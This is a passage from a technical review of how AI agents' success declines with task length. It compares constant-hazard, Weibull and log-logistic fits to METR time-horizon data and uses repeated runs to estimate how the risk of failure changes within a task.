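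Shorter reasoning is a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-8B's output on Zhao's chains rose from 144 tokens per step in the 24-step task to 195 in the 48-step task. By contrast, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context made models reason more briefly and check their work less often, and that telling them to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy.

The error rate also rose within a run. With a constant error rate, a chain's success rate over 48 steps would be the square of its rate over the first 24. Averaged over the pilot's chains, the predicted success rate on the 48-step tasks is at least 51%. The measured rate was 49.5 percentage points lower, and no more than 22% of runs got every step right. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate over 96 steps was 13.2 points below the corresponding prediction.

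Restarting from a correct midpoint removed the increase in failures. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the true result of step 24. Of the runs still correct at the start of each six-step block, between 1.4% and 4.6% failed within it, much as in the first 24 steps of an ordinary short task. The later calculations were therefore no harder in themselves. The restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so it doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Restarting this way in practice would require a way to confirm that the midpoint is correct.

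Steps can become harder in a longer task even when none of them uses an earlier result. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B separate expressions with all the numbers written out. The model's success rate on the first 24 expressions was 99.9% when the task contained 24 expressions and 3.6 percentage points lower when it contained 48.

In the letter-replacement task used by Hou and colleagues, the model can likewise replace each letter without considering the others, yet accuracy fell faster than exponentially. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 across their models and tasks, so the models were far from the limits of their context windows. But the researchers usually put ten problems in each prompt, which made the full text much longer than a single sequence. They also scored whole sequences, so their results do not show whether longer sequences made only the later steps less accurate or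 every step.

Splitting a task has limits too. When Hou and colleagues divided their symbol-string multiplications into three parts instead of two, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly half the time rose only from 136 symbols to 155. Splitting also added errors when the parts were combined. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash combined two correct halves into a correct answer only 82% of the time.

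Zhao's results are strong evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, because the effect appeared in four separate sets of 100 chains. They do not establish that it fails for software tasks. The experiments tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools, and a task with twice as many steps does not necessarily take a person twice as long. Zhao is the sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao wrote the analysis plans before seeing the results and released the code, but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry.

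### Steps taken by agents

Agents choose their own actions, which makes their steps harder to score. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used a simple task with a known number of steps. The agent has to follow a chain of hidden links to a target, and it must inspect each point with a tool to see where to go next, so it cannot plan the route in advance.

The nine models were mostly from 2024, and most solved the two-step version nearly every time. At 16 steps, none succeeded more than a third of the time. Each prediction for 16 steps in this table is the square of the model's success rate at 8 steps, which is what a constant error rate per step would give. These predictions are not from the paper.

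| Model | 8 steps, measured | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The first two models did far worse than a constant rate predicts. Across this task and three others that involved tracking changing information, Mittal found that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, the exponential failed for some of the stronger models on the agent task.

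Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the error rate rises. But accuracy can fall even when ε is constant if one wrong result makes the following ones wrong, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. With an ε of 5% and no recovery, 95% of runs would be correct at step 1 and 36% at step 20. To measure a change in ε, one would have to count only the runs that were still correct before each step.

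More seriously, the paper's projections don't match its own formula. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 without explaining how it was calculated. The middle column below shows the success rates that Mittal says the exponential formula gives at that reliability, and the last column shows what it actually gives.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 raised to the number of steps |
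| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 24% | effectively zero |

No other single per-step reliability would produce these projections either. A 42% success rate at 8 steps requires a reliability of about 0.90, while 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.99. Mittal may have projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. The combinations with almost no errors would keep that average high at long lengths, while the others fell to zero. In that case, the projections describe a mixture of models and tasks, and an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.61 would do far worse.

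Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because shortening the history made performance fall faster. But this also removed the agent's earlier working, which may have been useful. In the running-sum task, where only the latest total matters, the same kind of shortening helped. Neither result isolates the effect of length as well as Zhao's comparison of identical steps.

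*ChainWorld* (2026) tests newer agents on chains of separate desktop-computer tasks. The best of the four models tested, GPT-5.5, completed 31% of the chains. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 all completed more chains when they received the tasks over several turns instead of all at once. The tasks and the total number of allowed actions were the same in both cases, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the difference. However, the two arrangements also let the models divide their actions among the tasks differently, which may have contributed.

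## Curves fitted to agents' success against human task time

METR's results are the main evidence on whether agents have a constant hazard in software work. METR has released each agent's results on each task, so outsiders can fit their own curves. The first attempt seemed to support a constant hazard.

### Ord's half-life

For each of six agents, Ord fitted an exponential curve to METR's chart of success rates by range of task length. The exponentials fit about as well overall as METR's log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one parameter, the half-life, while the log-logistic has two. A curve with fewer parameters is less able to fit noise, so an equally good fit counts in its favor.

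Ord also checked the prediction that, with a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days in the results Ord used. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. But the matching doubling times are weak evidence for an exponential curve, because any curve that keeps its shape while its scale grows gives the same result.

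People's success rates did not fit a constant hazard as well. The professionals METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but they were still above 20% at twelve hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Differences in ability could also explain the result. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the combined curve would fall more slowly than an exponential.

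Ord claimed that agents' hazard was roughly constant on METR's tasks and that the data did not yet justify a more complicated model, but called the results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical comparison of the curves.

### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Gus Hamilton made such a comparison in January 2026, using a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s is the task length at which success has fallen to about 37%, and κ is the shape. The hazard rate at length t is (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1). It is constant when κ is 1, which makes the curve exponential, and it falls with length when κ is below 1. For example, if κ is 0.6, the hazard rate at ten hours is 40% of the rate at one hour. An agent that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate.

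Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a larger s, meaning a lower hazard at every length, but κ showed no clear trend.

These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard claim, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord (2026) wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

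That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models attempted largely the same tasks, and anything about the tasks that lowers κ will lower it for every model. A κ fitted across tasks also compares short tasks with different, longer ones instead of tracking an agent through a single task, so it could be below 1 either because agents become more reliable as they work or because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

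Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes, as estimated by METR) but an unremarkable 80% horizon (42 minutes). Ord expected a more human-like κ, but the estimate was close to that of other models. A Weibull curve gives the ratio between the two horizons, about 7 to 1, when κ is 0.59, so the horizons are consistent with the estimate.

In Hamilton's comparison, METR's log-logistic curve fit only slightly better than the Weibull. Ord still slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before taking the data into account.

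### Slopes of METR's curves

METR's own fits also suggest that the hazard is not constant. A constant hazard would give an exponential curve, whose slope at its half-life is equivalent to a β of 1.39. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton ran METR's published code and listed the fitted slopes for 14 AI models and for people. The models' slopes average about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which converts to a β of about 0.87 when divided by ln(2).

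| Curve | Slope β | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 1.39 at the half-life | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 (steepest of the 14) | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Average of the 14 models | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 (flattest of the 14) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| People | 0.56 | 0.08 |

All 14 slopes are flatter than the exponential's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-steepest slope, so Ord's check on the ratio of horizons happened to use one of the models whose slopes are closest to what a constant hazard predicts.

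The Weibull and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart because they decline almost identically near the 50% horizon. At that point, a Weibull curve has the same slope as a log-logistic curve with a β of 1.39 × κ. A κ of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.83, close to the models' average, and the human κ of 0.37 corresponds to a β of 0.51, close to the human β of 0.56.

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's code made the slopes slightly too flat. METR fits each curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, but the code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This penalty, a form of regularization, pulled the slopes toward zero. Barry (2026) reported in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

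Hilton's slopes come from the code before this correction, but the correction does not bring them near 1.39. Barry also fitted a version that has no penalty and uses one slope for all models. Its 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.2 times its 80% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.84.

### Horizons far from 50%

The choice of curve matters most for very high and very low success rates. The table below applies all three formulas to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

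| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 10% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 8.7 minutes | 3.2 hours | 10 hours | 33 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 3.0 minutes | 2.0 hours | 10 hours | 125 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 10 hours | 74 hours |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two across the three curves, and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Compared with the exponential, the other two curves make the agent less reliable on short tasks and more successful on very long ones. The 80% and 99% horizons scale in proportion to the 50% horizon. The longest 50% horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 were about 27 hours, for which the 99% horizon would be 23 minutes under the exponential and 8 minutes or 84 seconds under the other two curves.

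Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's, whereas in the table it is about a sixth. The ratio depends on the fitted slopes, and a log-logistic with a β of 1.13 instead of 0.87 would reproduce Ord's figure. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

The curves also give different estimates of how long each further improvement in reliability will take. Ord used the exponential and a seven-month doubling time to calculate that each extra "nine" (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) would take two more years. An extra nine requires the half-life to grow tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings. The next table repeats the calculation for all three curves and adds the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues.

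| Curve | Growth in horizon needed to go from 99% to 99.9% | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 14 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 47 times | 39 months | 20 months |

Faster progress has cut Ord's estimated wait from two years to one, but using a Weibull curve would add most of that year back. These estimates all assume that the doubling time stays constant and that the curve keeps the same shape as models improve.

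Testing agents on short tasks is the easiest way to choose between the curves. On three-minute tasks, the agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed 99.7% of the time under the exponential, 99% under the log-logistic and 97% under the Weibull. A sample of a few hundred independent tasks could distinguish 99% from 97%. On 80-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 14% of the time under the log-logistic and 9% under the Weibull, so a test would need at least 160 independent tasks, each representing two weeks of human work.

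Failures on very short tasks may have little to do with length, though. Barry notes that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and cites research in which people failed trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Barry therefore tried capping the log-logistic curve at 99.5%. Under that cap, an agent can't reach 99.9% success on even the shortest task, so the time until agents reach that level depends on raising the cap, not on lengthening the horizon.

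### Harder tasks instead of more steps

In both constant-hazard and Weibull models, a longer task exposes the agent to the risk of failure for longer. Hilton instead proposed that long tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one particularly difficult part.

In this model, every part of a task has a difficulty drawn at random from the same distribution. A task with n_T parts gets n_T random numbers, and only the largest, its hardest part, matters. The agent gets n_M random numbers from the same distribution, with a higher n_M for a more capable agent, and succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. The overall largest number is equally likely to be any of the n_M + n_T numbers, so

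P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This has the form of a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to predict contests such as chess games. Each side has a score, and a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its score to its opponent's. If n_T is proportional to human task time, the formula becomes METR's log-logistic curve with a β of exactly 1. Hilton's argument gives a reason for METR's formula, which METR chose because it fits, and also predicts the slope.

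The prediction is fairly accurate. A β of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average β of 0.87 is closer to 1 than to the exponential's 1.39. Hilton suggests that most of the slopes fall below 1 because human times are a noisy measure of n_T, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted curve. Noise would also flatten an exponential's slope, but lowering it from 1.39 to 0.87 would take much more flattening.

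If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, its chance of completing a two-day task is 25% under a constant hazard and 33% under Hilton's model, where doubling n_T changes the odds of success from 1:1 to 1:2. METR's average slope implies 35%.

Hilton acknowledged that neither model is realistic. The constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and the Bradley–Terry model leaves out failures on parts easier than the hardest one. In reply, Ord objected to comparing only the two largest numbers and suggested modeling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty that the agent has to pass one after another. The constant-hazard model would be the special case in which every challenge is equally hard, and at the opposite extreme the hardest challenge would almost entirely determine the outcome. Hilton also thought the ideal model would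 include both more parts and harder parts, but expected the data to be too noisy to fit such a model.

If Hilton is right, a deduction test would predict agents' horizons poorly. The inferences in a benchmark such as ProLong are all about equally simple, so it contains nothing like the rare, difficult part that determines whether an agent succeeds at a long software task. A model could have a very low error rate on simple inferences and still fail at that part.

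### Sensitivity to the tasks and the fitting method

The evidence for any particular curve comes from few tasks at each length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, of which there seem to have been six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The logistic curve fitted to these results fell between them and gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

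Shash42 also suspected that the logistic formula produced the exponential growth in horizons. A METR employee replied that other formulas gave the same growth, and posted an example using straight lines. Another commenter estimated success rates locally, without assuming any overall formula, and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. The growth trend therefore does not depend on the choice of curve, so it cannot be used to determine which curve is right.

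By 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, but none longer than 30 hours. Barry tested how much the results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on the analysis. This model's results were the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
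| Counting every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7.2 hours |

All these figures are within METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but they are all lower than the headline result.

The strangest result is that giving the agent a better record on short, easy tasks lowers its estimated 50% horizon by a quarter. This is because the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of easy tasks and the agent succeeds on only 90%, a flatter curve fits much better. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper, and the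 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

A few odd failures on very short tasks could therefore explain some of the flatness that counts against a constant hazard. The curve would also be flatter than an exponential if agents had a constant hazard plus a fixed chance of failing any task, whatever its length.

Barry compared the curves' predictions by repeatedly leaving out one family of similar tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The shared-slope logistic did best. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic and a local regression with no fixed formula were all slightly worse, by similar amounts. Barry did not include an exponential. The shared slope's success suggests that much of the variation between the slopes in Hilton's list is noise, so a difference such as 0.8 against 0.9 is probably weak evidence of a real difference between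 the models.

The effect of the public tasks came mainly from five machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the large effect showed how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

### Noise in the human times

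Barry was least certain about errors in the human task times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's own estimates, which it uses when no person has completed the task, are within a factor of four.

Such errors bias the horizons of the strongest models upward. The largest values in any noisy list are likely to be overestimates, so many of METR's longest tasks probably take less time than recorded. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the 7.6-hour figure for Opus 4.6, but for frontier models Barry could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

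The adjustment also makes the curve steeper. For Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons from METR's corrected fit imply a β of about 0.6, and the adjusted horizons imply about 0.8. Measurement error therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the gap between METR's slopes and the exponential's 1.39.

A different problem with the human times makes the horizons too low. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got it wrong. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error multiplied every task's length by the same factor, it would only rescale the horizontal axis, changing the half-life but not β or κ. If that factor grew with task length,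 the curve's shape would change too. Using stronger people on the harder tasks might produce such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so.

### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

METR's formula gives an agent the same chance of success on every task of a given length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, dropped this assumption by using item-response theory, which educational testers developed to score exams. The method jointly estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, as it would for test-takers and exam questions. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount specific to that task.

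The random part was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task more than 20 times as long. Moss treated the human times as exact, so some of this spread is measurement error.

A spread of this size could by itself explain why METR's curves are flatter than an exponential. If every task has a constant hazard, but the hazards of equally long tasks vary with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.7, the average curve has a slope of about 0.8 at its midpoint, close to the mean of 0.87 in METR's fits. The flat slopes rule out a single constant hazard for all tasks, but they are compatible with a different constant hazard for each task. Testing that explanation requires repeated runs of the same task.

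Moss concluded, more controversially, that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. The 80% horizon depends on whether the task is of average difficulty for its length or picked at random. Hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy tasks raise it, so the horizon is shorter for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

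Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to results from all tasks at each length, both hard and easy, so the slope already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the horizon for an average task, but was not convinced that it represented a random task either. Barry had built a similar model that put recent models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures. Barry suspected that Moss's estimates were so low because Moss's model treated errors in METR's estimated task times as differences in difficulty. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks weak.

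The waiting times for extra reliability assume a steady doubling time, but in Moss's analysis four different growth curves fitted the models' progress up to December 2025 about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon would reach one month of work in September 2028 on average, and with a form of accelerating growth it would do so in November 2027.

Moss assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the line with a spline, a smooth, flexible curve. They fitted it to results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and required only that difficulty never decrease as tasks get longer. All the models shared one spline, since Barry had found that fitting a separate one for each model did not improve the predictions.

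The shared spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were, on average, barely harder for the AI models than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

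Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on families of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted success better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures, although the difference on a single measure was often too small to be certain. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly models from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line gave almost the same results.

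The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate per human minute. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 80% of two-minute tasks would complete only 3.5% of half-hour tasks, because they are 15 times as long. If the two kinds of task are almost equally difficult, the agent's success rates on them should be similar. Either the extra minutes in METR's half-hour tasks contain few steps at which an agent could fail, or those tasks happen to have easier steps. Either way, a minute of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of equally risky steps.

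Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could change again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the suite they analyzed. A straight line fitted to longer tasks would not show another flat or unusually steep stretch.

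## Repeated runs of the same task

Running an agent on the same task repeatedly shows how much of its success depends on which task it gets and how much on luck. This can help test whether each task has its own constant hazard.

### A falling hazard that no task has

Suppose an agent attempts tasks of several lengths. At every length, half the tasks are easy for it, with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 2 per hour. The last column shows the hazard rate implied by the pooled success curve.

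| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 0.10 |

If all the tasks shared one constant hazard, a success rate of 52% at one hour would fall to 27% at two hours and 7% at four. The pooled rate falls much more slowly, and the apparent hazard drops from 1.05 per hour for the shortest tasks to about 0.1 for long ones, although no task's hazard changes. The hard tasks make up half the attempts at every length, but only 13% of the successes at one hour and 2% at two. Beyond two hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, for which an extra hour adds little risk.

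A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.37 passes through the pooled rates at one and four hours and misses the two-hour rate by one percentage point. This happens to be the κ that Hamilton (2026) found for people. Someone who took κ to describe a single task would conclude that the risk of failure falls steeply as the work goes on, which is false for every task in the example.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length are called task heterogeneity. In survival analysis, the unobserved difficulty is called frailty, a term from the study of human mortality. Frail people tend to die earlier, leaving healthier survivors, so a population's death rate can fall even while each person's risk stays the same or rises. Ord warned in a footnote to the half-life paper that the same effect could hide constant hazards in METR's results. Ord later concluded that agents' hazard declines as a task goes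 on, but the Weibull fits behind that conclusion cannot rule out this effect.

### What the slope of a curve can rule out

Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a β of at most 1 can come from tasks with constant hazards that differ between tasks. The case of β = 1 is easy to check. Suppose the hazard rates λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h, so that low rates are the most common. The average success rate is then

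S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is METR's formula with a slope of exactly 1, which Hilton derived by assuming that the hardest part of a task decides the outcome. Two very different accounts of failure therefore predict the same curve. A β below 1 requires a distribution of hazard rates with a longer tail.

A mixture of constant hazards cannot produce a β above 1, because its average hazard can only fall or stay level, while the hazard of a curve with β above 1 rises before it falls. Most of METR's fitted slopes are below 1.

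The tasks need not have constant hazards. Zhao also considers tasks whose hazard changes as the work proceeds, with a success rate of

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here Z is the difficulty of the individual task, and k is the within-task shape, which is the same for every task. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Zhao proves that such tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. The same holds for Weibull curves, with κ in place of β.

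A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within a task might be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the curve more precisely would not narrow the range. Zhao illustrated this by simulating tasks with constant hazards and unequal difficulties. A Weibull curve fitted to one run of each gave a κ of 0.53.

### What a second run adds

Suppose the agent in the example attempts every one-hour task twice. On an easy task, both runs succeed with probability e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.1) = e^(−0.2), which is also the agent's success rate on an easy two-hour task. The same is true of hard tasks. Averaged over all tasks, both runs succeed 42% of the time, the same as the single-run success rate at two hours. With constant hazards, this equality holds for any mixture of difficulties, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length.

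The result of one run also helps predict the result of the next. In the example, an agent that completes a one-hour task has an 80% chance of completing it again, while an agent that fails has a 21% chance of succeeding on its next attempt. If all the tasks were equally difficult, both figures would be 52%.

For other within-task shapes, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of difficulty Z is

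exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right side is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. To estimate k, a researcher finds the length at which a single run succeeds as often as both runs in a pair do at length t. If r is that length divided by t, then k = ln(2)/ln(r). For example, if both runs in a pair succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run does on 90-minute tasks, r is 1.5 and k is about 1.7.

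The following table applies this to an agent whose log-logistic curve has a β of 0.8. The agent's single-run success rate at any given task length is the same in every row.

| k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds at the 50% horizon | Two runs both succeed | Ratio r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% | 2.4 |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 2 |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

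Runs agree more often when k is high. A high k means that success on tasks of a given difficulty drops quickly with length, from nearly certain to nearly impossible. The average over all tasks can then decline gradually only if the tasks differ widely in difficulty. In that case, most tasks of any one length are either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it, so repeated runs on those tasks give the same result.

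The direction of the change does not depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that r must be at least 2 at every length if the average hazard does not increase as a task goes on. An r below 2 is therefore evidence of a rising hazard, provided runs are independent for a given task and the mixture of difficulties does not change with length.

### How often METR's runs agree

When an agent repeats a task in METR's data, its runs all have the same outcome more often than task length alone would predict. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by agent and task and found that in 83% of the groups, either every run succeeded or every run failed. That share would be about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the success rate that METR's type of curve gives for the task's length.

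Even if all tasks of the same length were equally difficult, repeated runs of a task would often all succeed or all fail, because agents almost always complete very short tasks and almost always fail very long ones. Differences in difficulty matter most for tasks of intermediate length. With six runs of each one-hour task in the mixture example, all six would have the same outcome for 48% of tasks, compared with 3% if every task had the same 52% chance of success.

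A difficulty score for each task does not fully explain how often an agent's runs on the same task agree, because different tasks are hard for different agents. Nguyen and Fithian therefore allowed these runs to agree more than the task's difficulty implied. Their method gives less weight to extra runs of the same task, since these mostly repeat information. Ten new tasks improve the estimate of a horizon much more than ten more runs of an old task.

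Merlet Echavarría (2026), in *The Reliability Gap*, used METR's repeated runs to estimate a four-run horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. Zhao reports that this horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original data, and 2.39 times shorter in the enlarged suite. An agent with an ordinary horizon of ten hours would thus have a four-run horizon of a little over four hours.

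These ratios are smaller than a constant hazard allows. With a constant hazard, four runs of a task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a task four times as long, so the four-run horizon would be four times shorter than the one-run horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, the four-run horizon would be nearly seven times shorter for an agent with METR's average β of 0.87. Merlet Echavarría treated the ratio as a measure of reliability and did not use it to study how risk changes within a task. In Zhao's model, both ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6.

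### Estimates of the within-task shape

Zhao estimated k for individual models from METR's two public sets of results. The original has about 41,600 runs and the newer one about 24,000. They share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to single runs, then measured how far the curve had to shift along the time axis to match the success rate of pairs of runs.

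The table gives estimates, converted from Zhao's figures for 1/k, for six of the ten leading models in the newer set. Zhao counted a model as leading if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes.

| Model | Slope β of the curve | Within-task shape k | 95% interval for k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
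| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

All six slopes are below 1, but all six estimates of k are above 1. The interval for k was entirely above 1 for nine of the ten leading models in the newer set and for all five in the original set. No interval was entirely below 1 in more than 600 combinations of model and analysis. These combinations are not independent evidence, because the analyses reuse the same runs, and a model's hazard could still fall. But METR's repeated runs do not support the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

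A k of 2 would be a large departure from a constant hazard. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 66% of equally difficult two-hour tasks, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

The result weakens when the analysis includes only tasks for which METR has measured human times. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks lack a usable measurement. Without those tasks, the interval for k lay entirely above 1 for three of the five leading models in the original set and for none of the ten in the newer one. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to 1. Across all eligible models in the newer set, the typical k was about 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with measured times only and 1.0 with estimated times only, though the last figure comes from fewer models.

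Both subsets give a lower k than the full set, which is odd, possibly because the two kinds of task differ in difficulty. If the longest tasks, most of which have estimated times, are harder than those times suggest, pooled success will fall faster with length than it does within either subset. That would narrow the gap between the single-run and paired curves and raise k. Zhao considers such a difference and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but could not confirm either.

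Random errors in the human times would usually have the opposite effect, because they flatten both curves and increase the distance between them. When Zhao adjusted for METR's estimate of these errors, the typical k of leading models in the newer set rose from 1.9 to 2.3. The adjustment can overcorrect if the errors are of a different kind, so the increase is weak evidence for a higher k.

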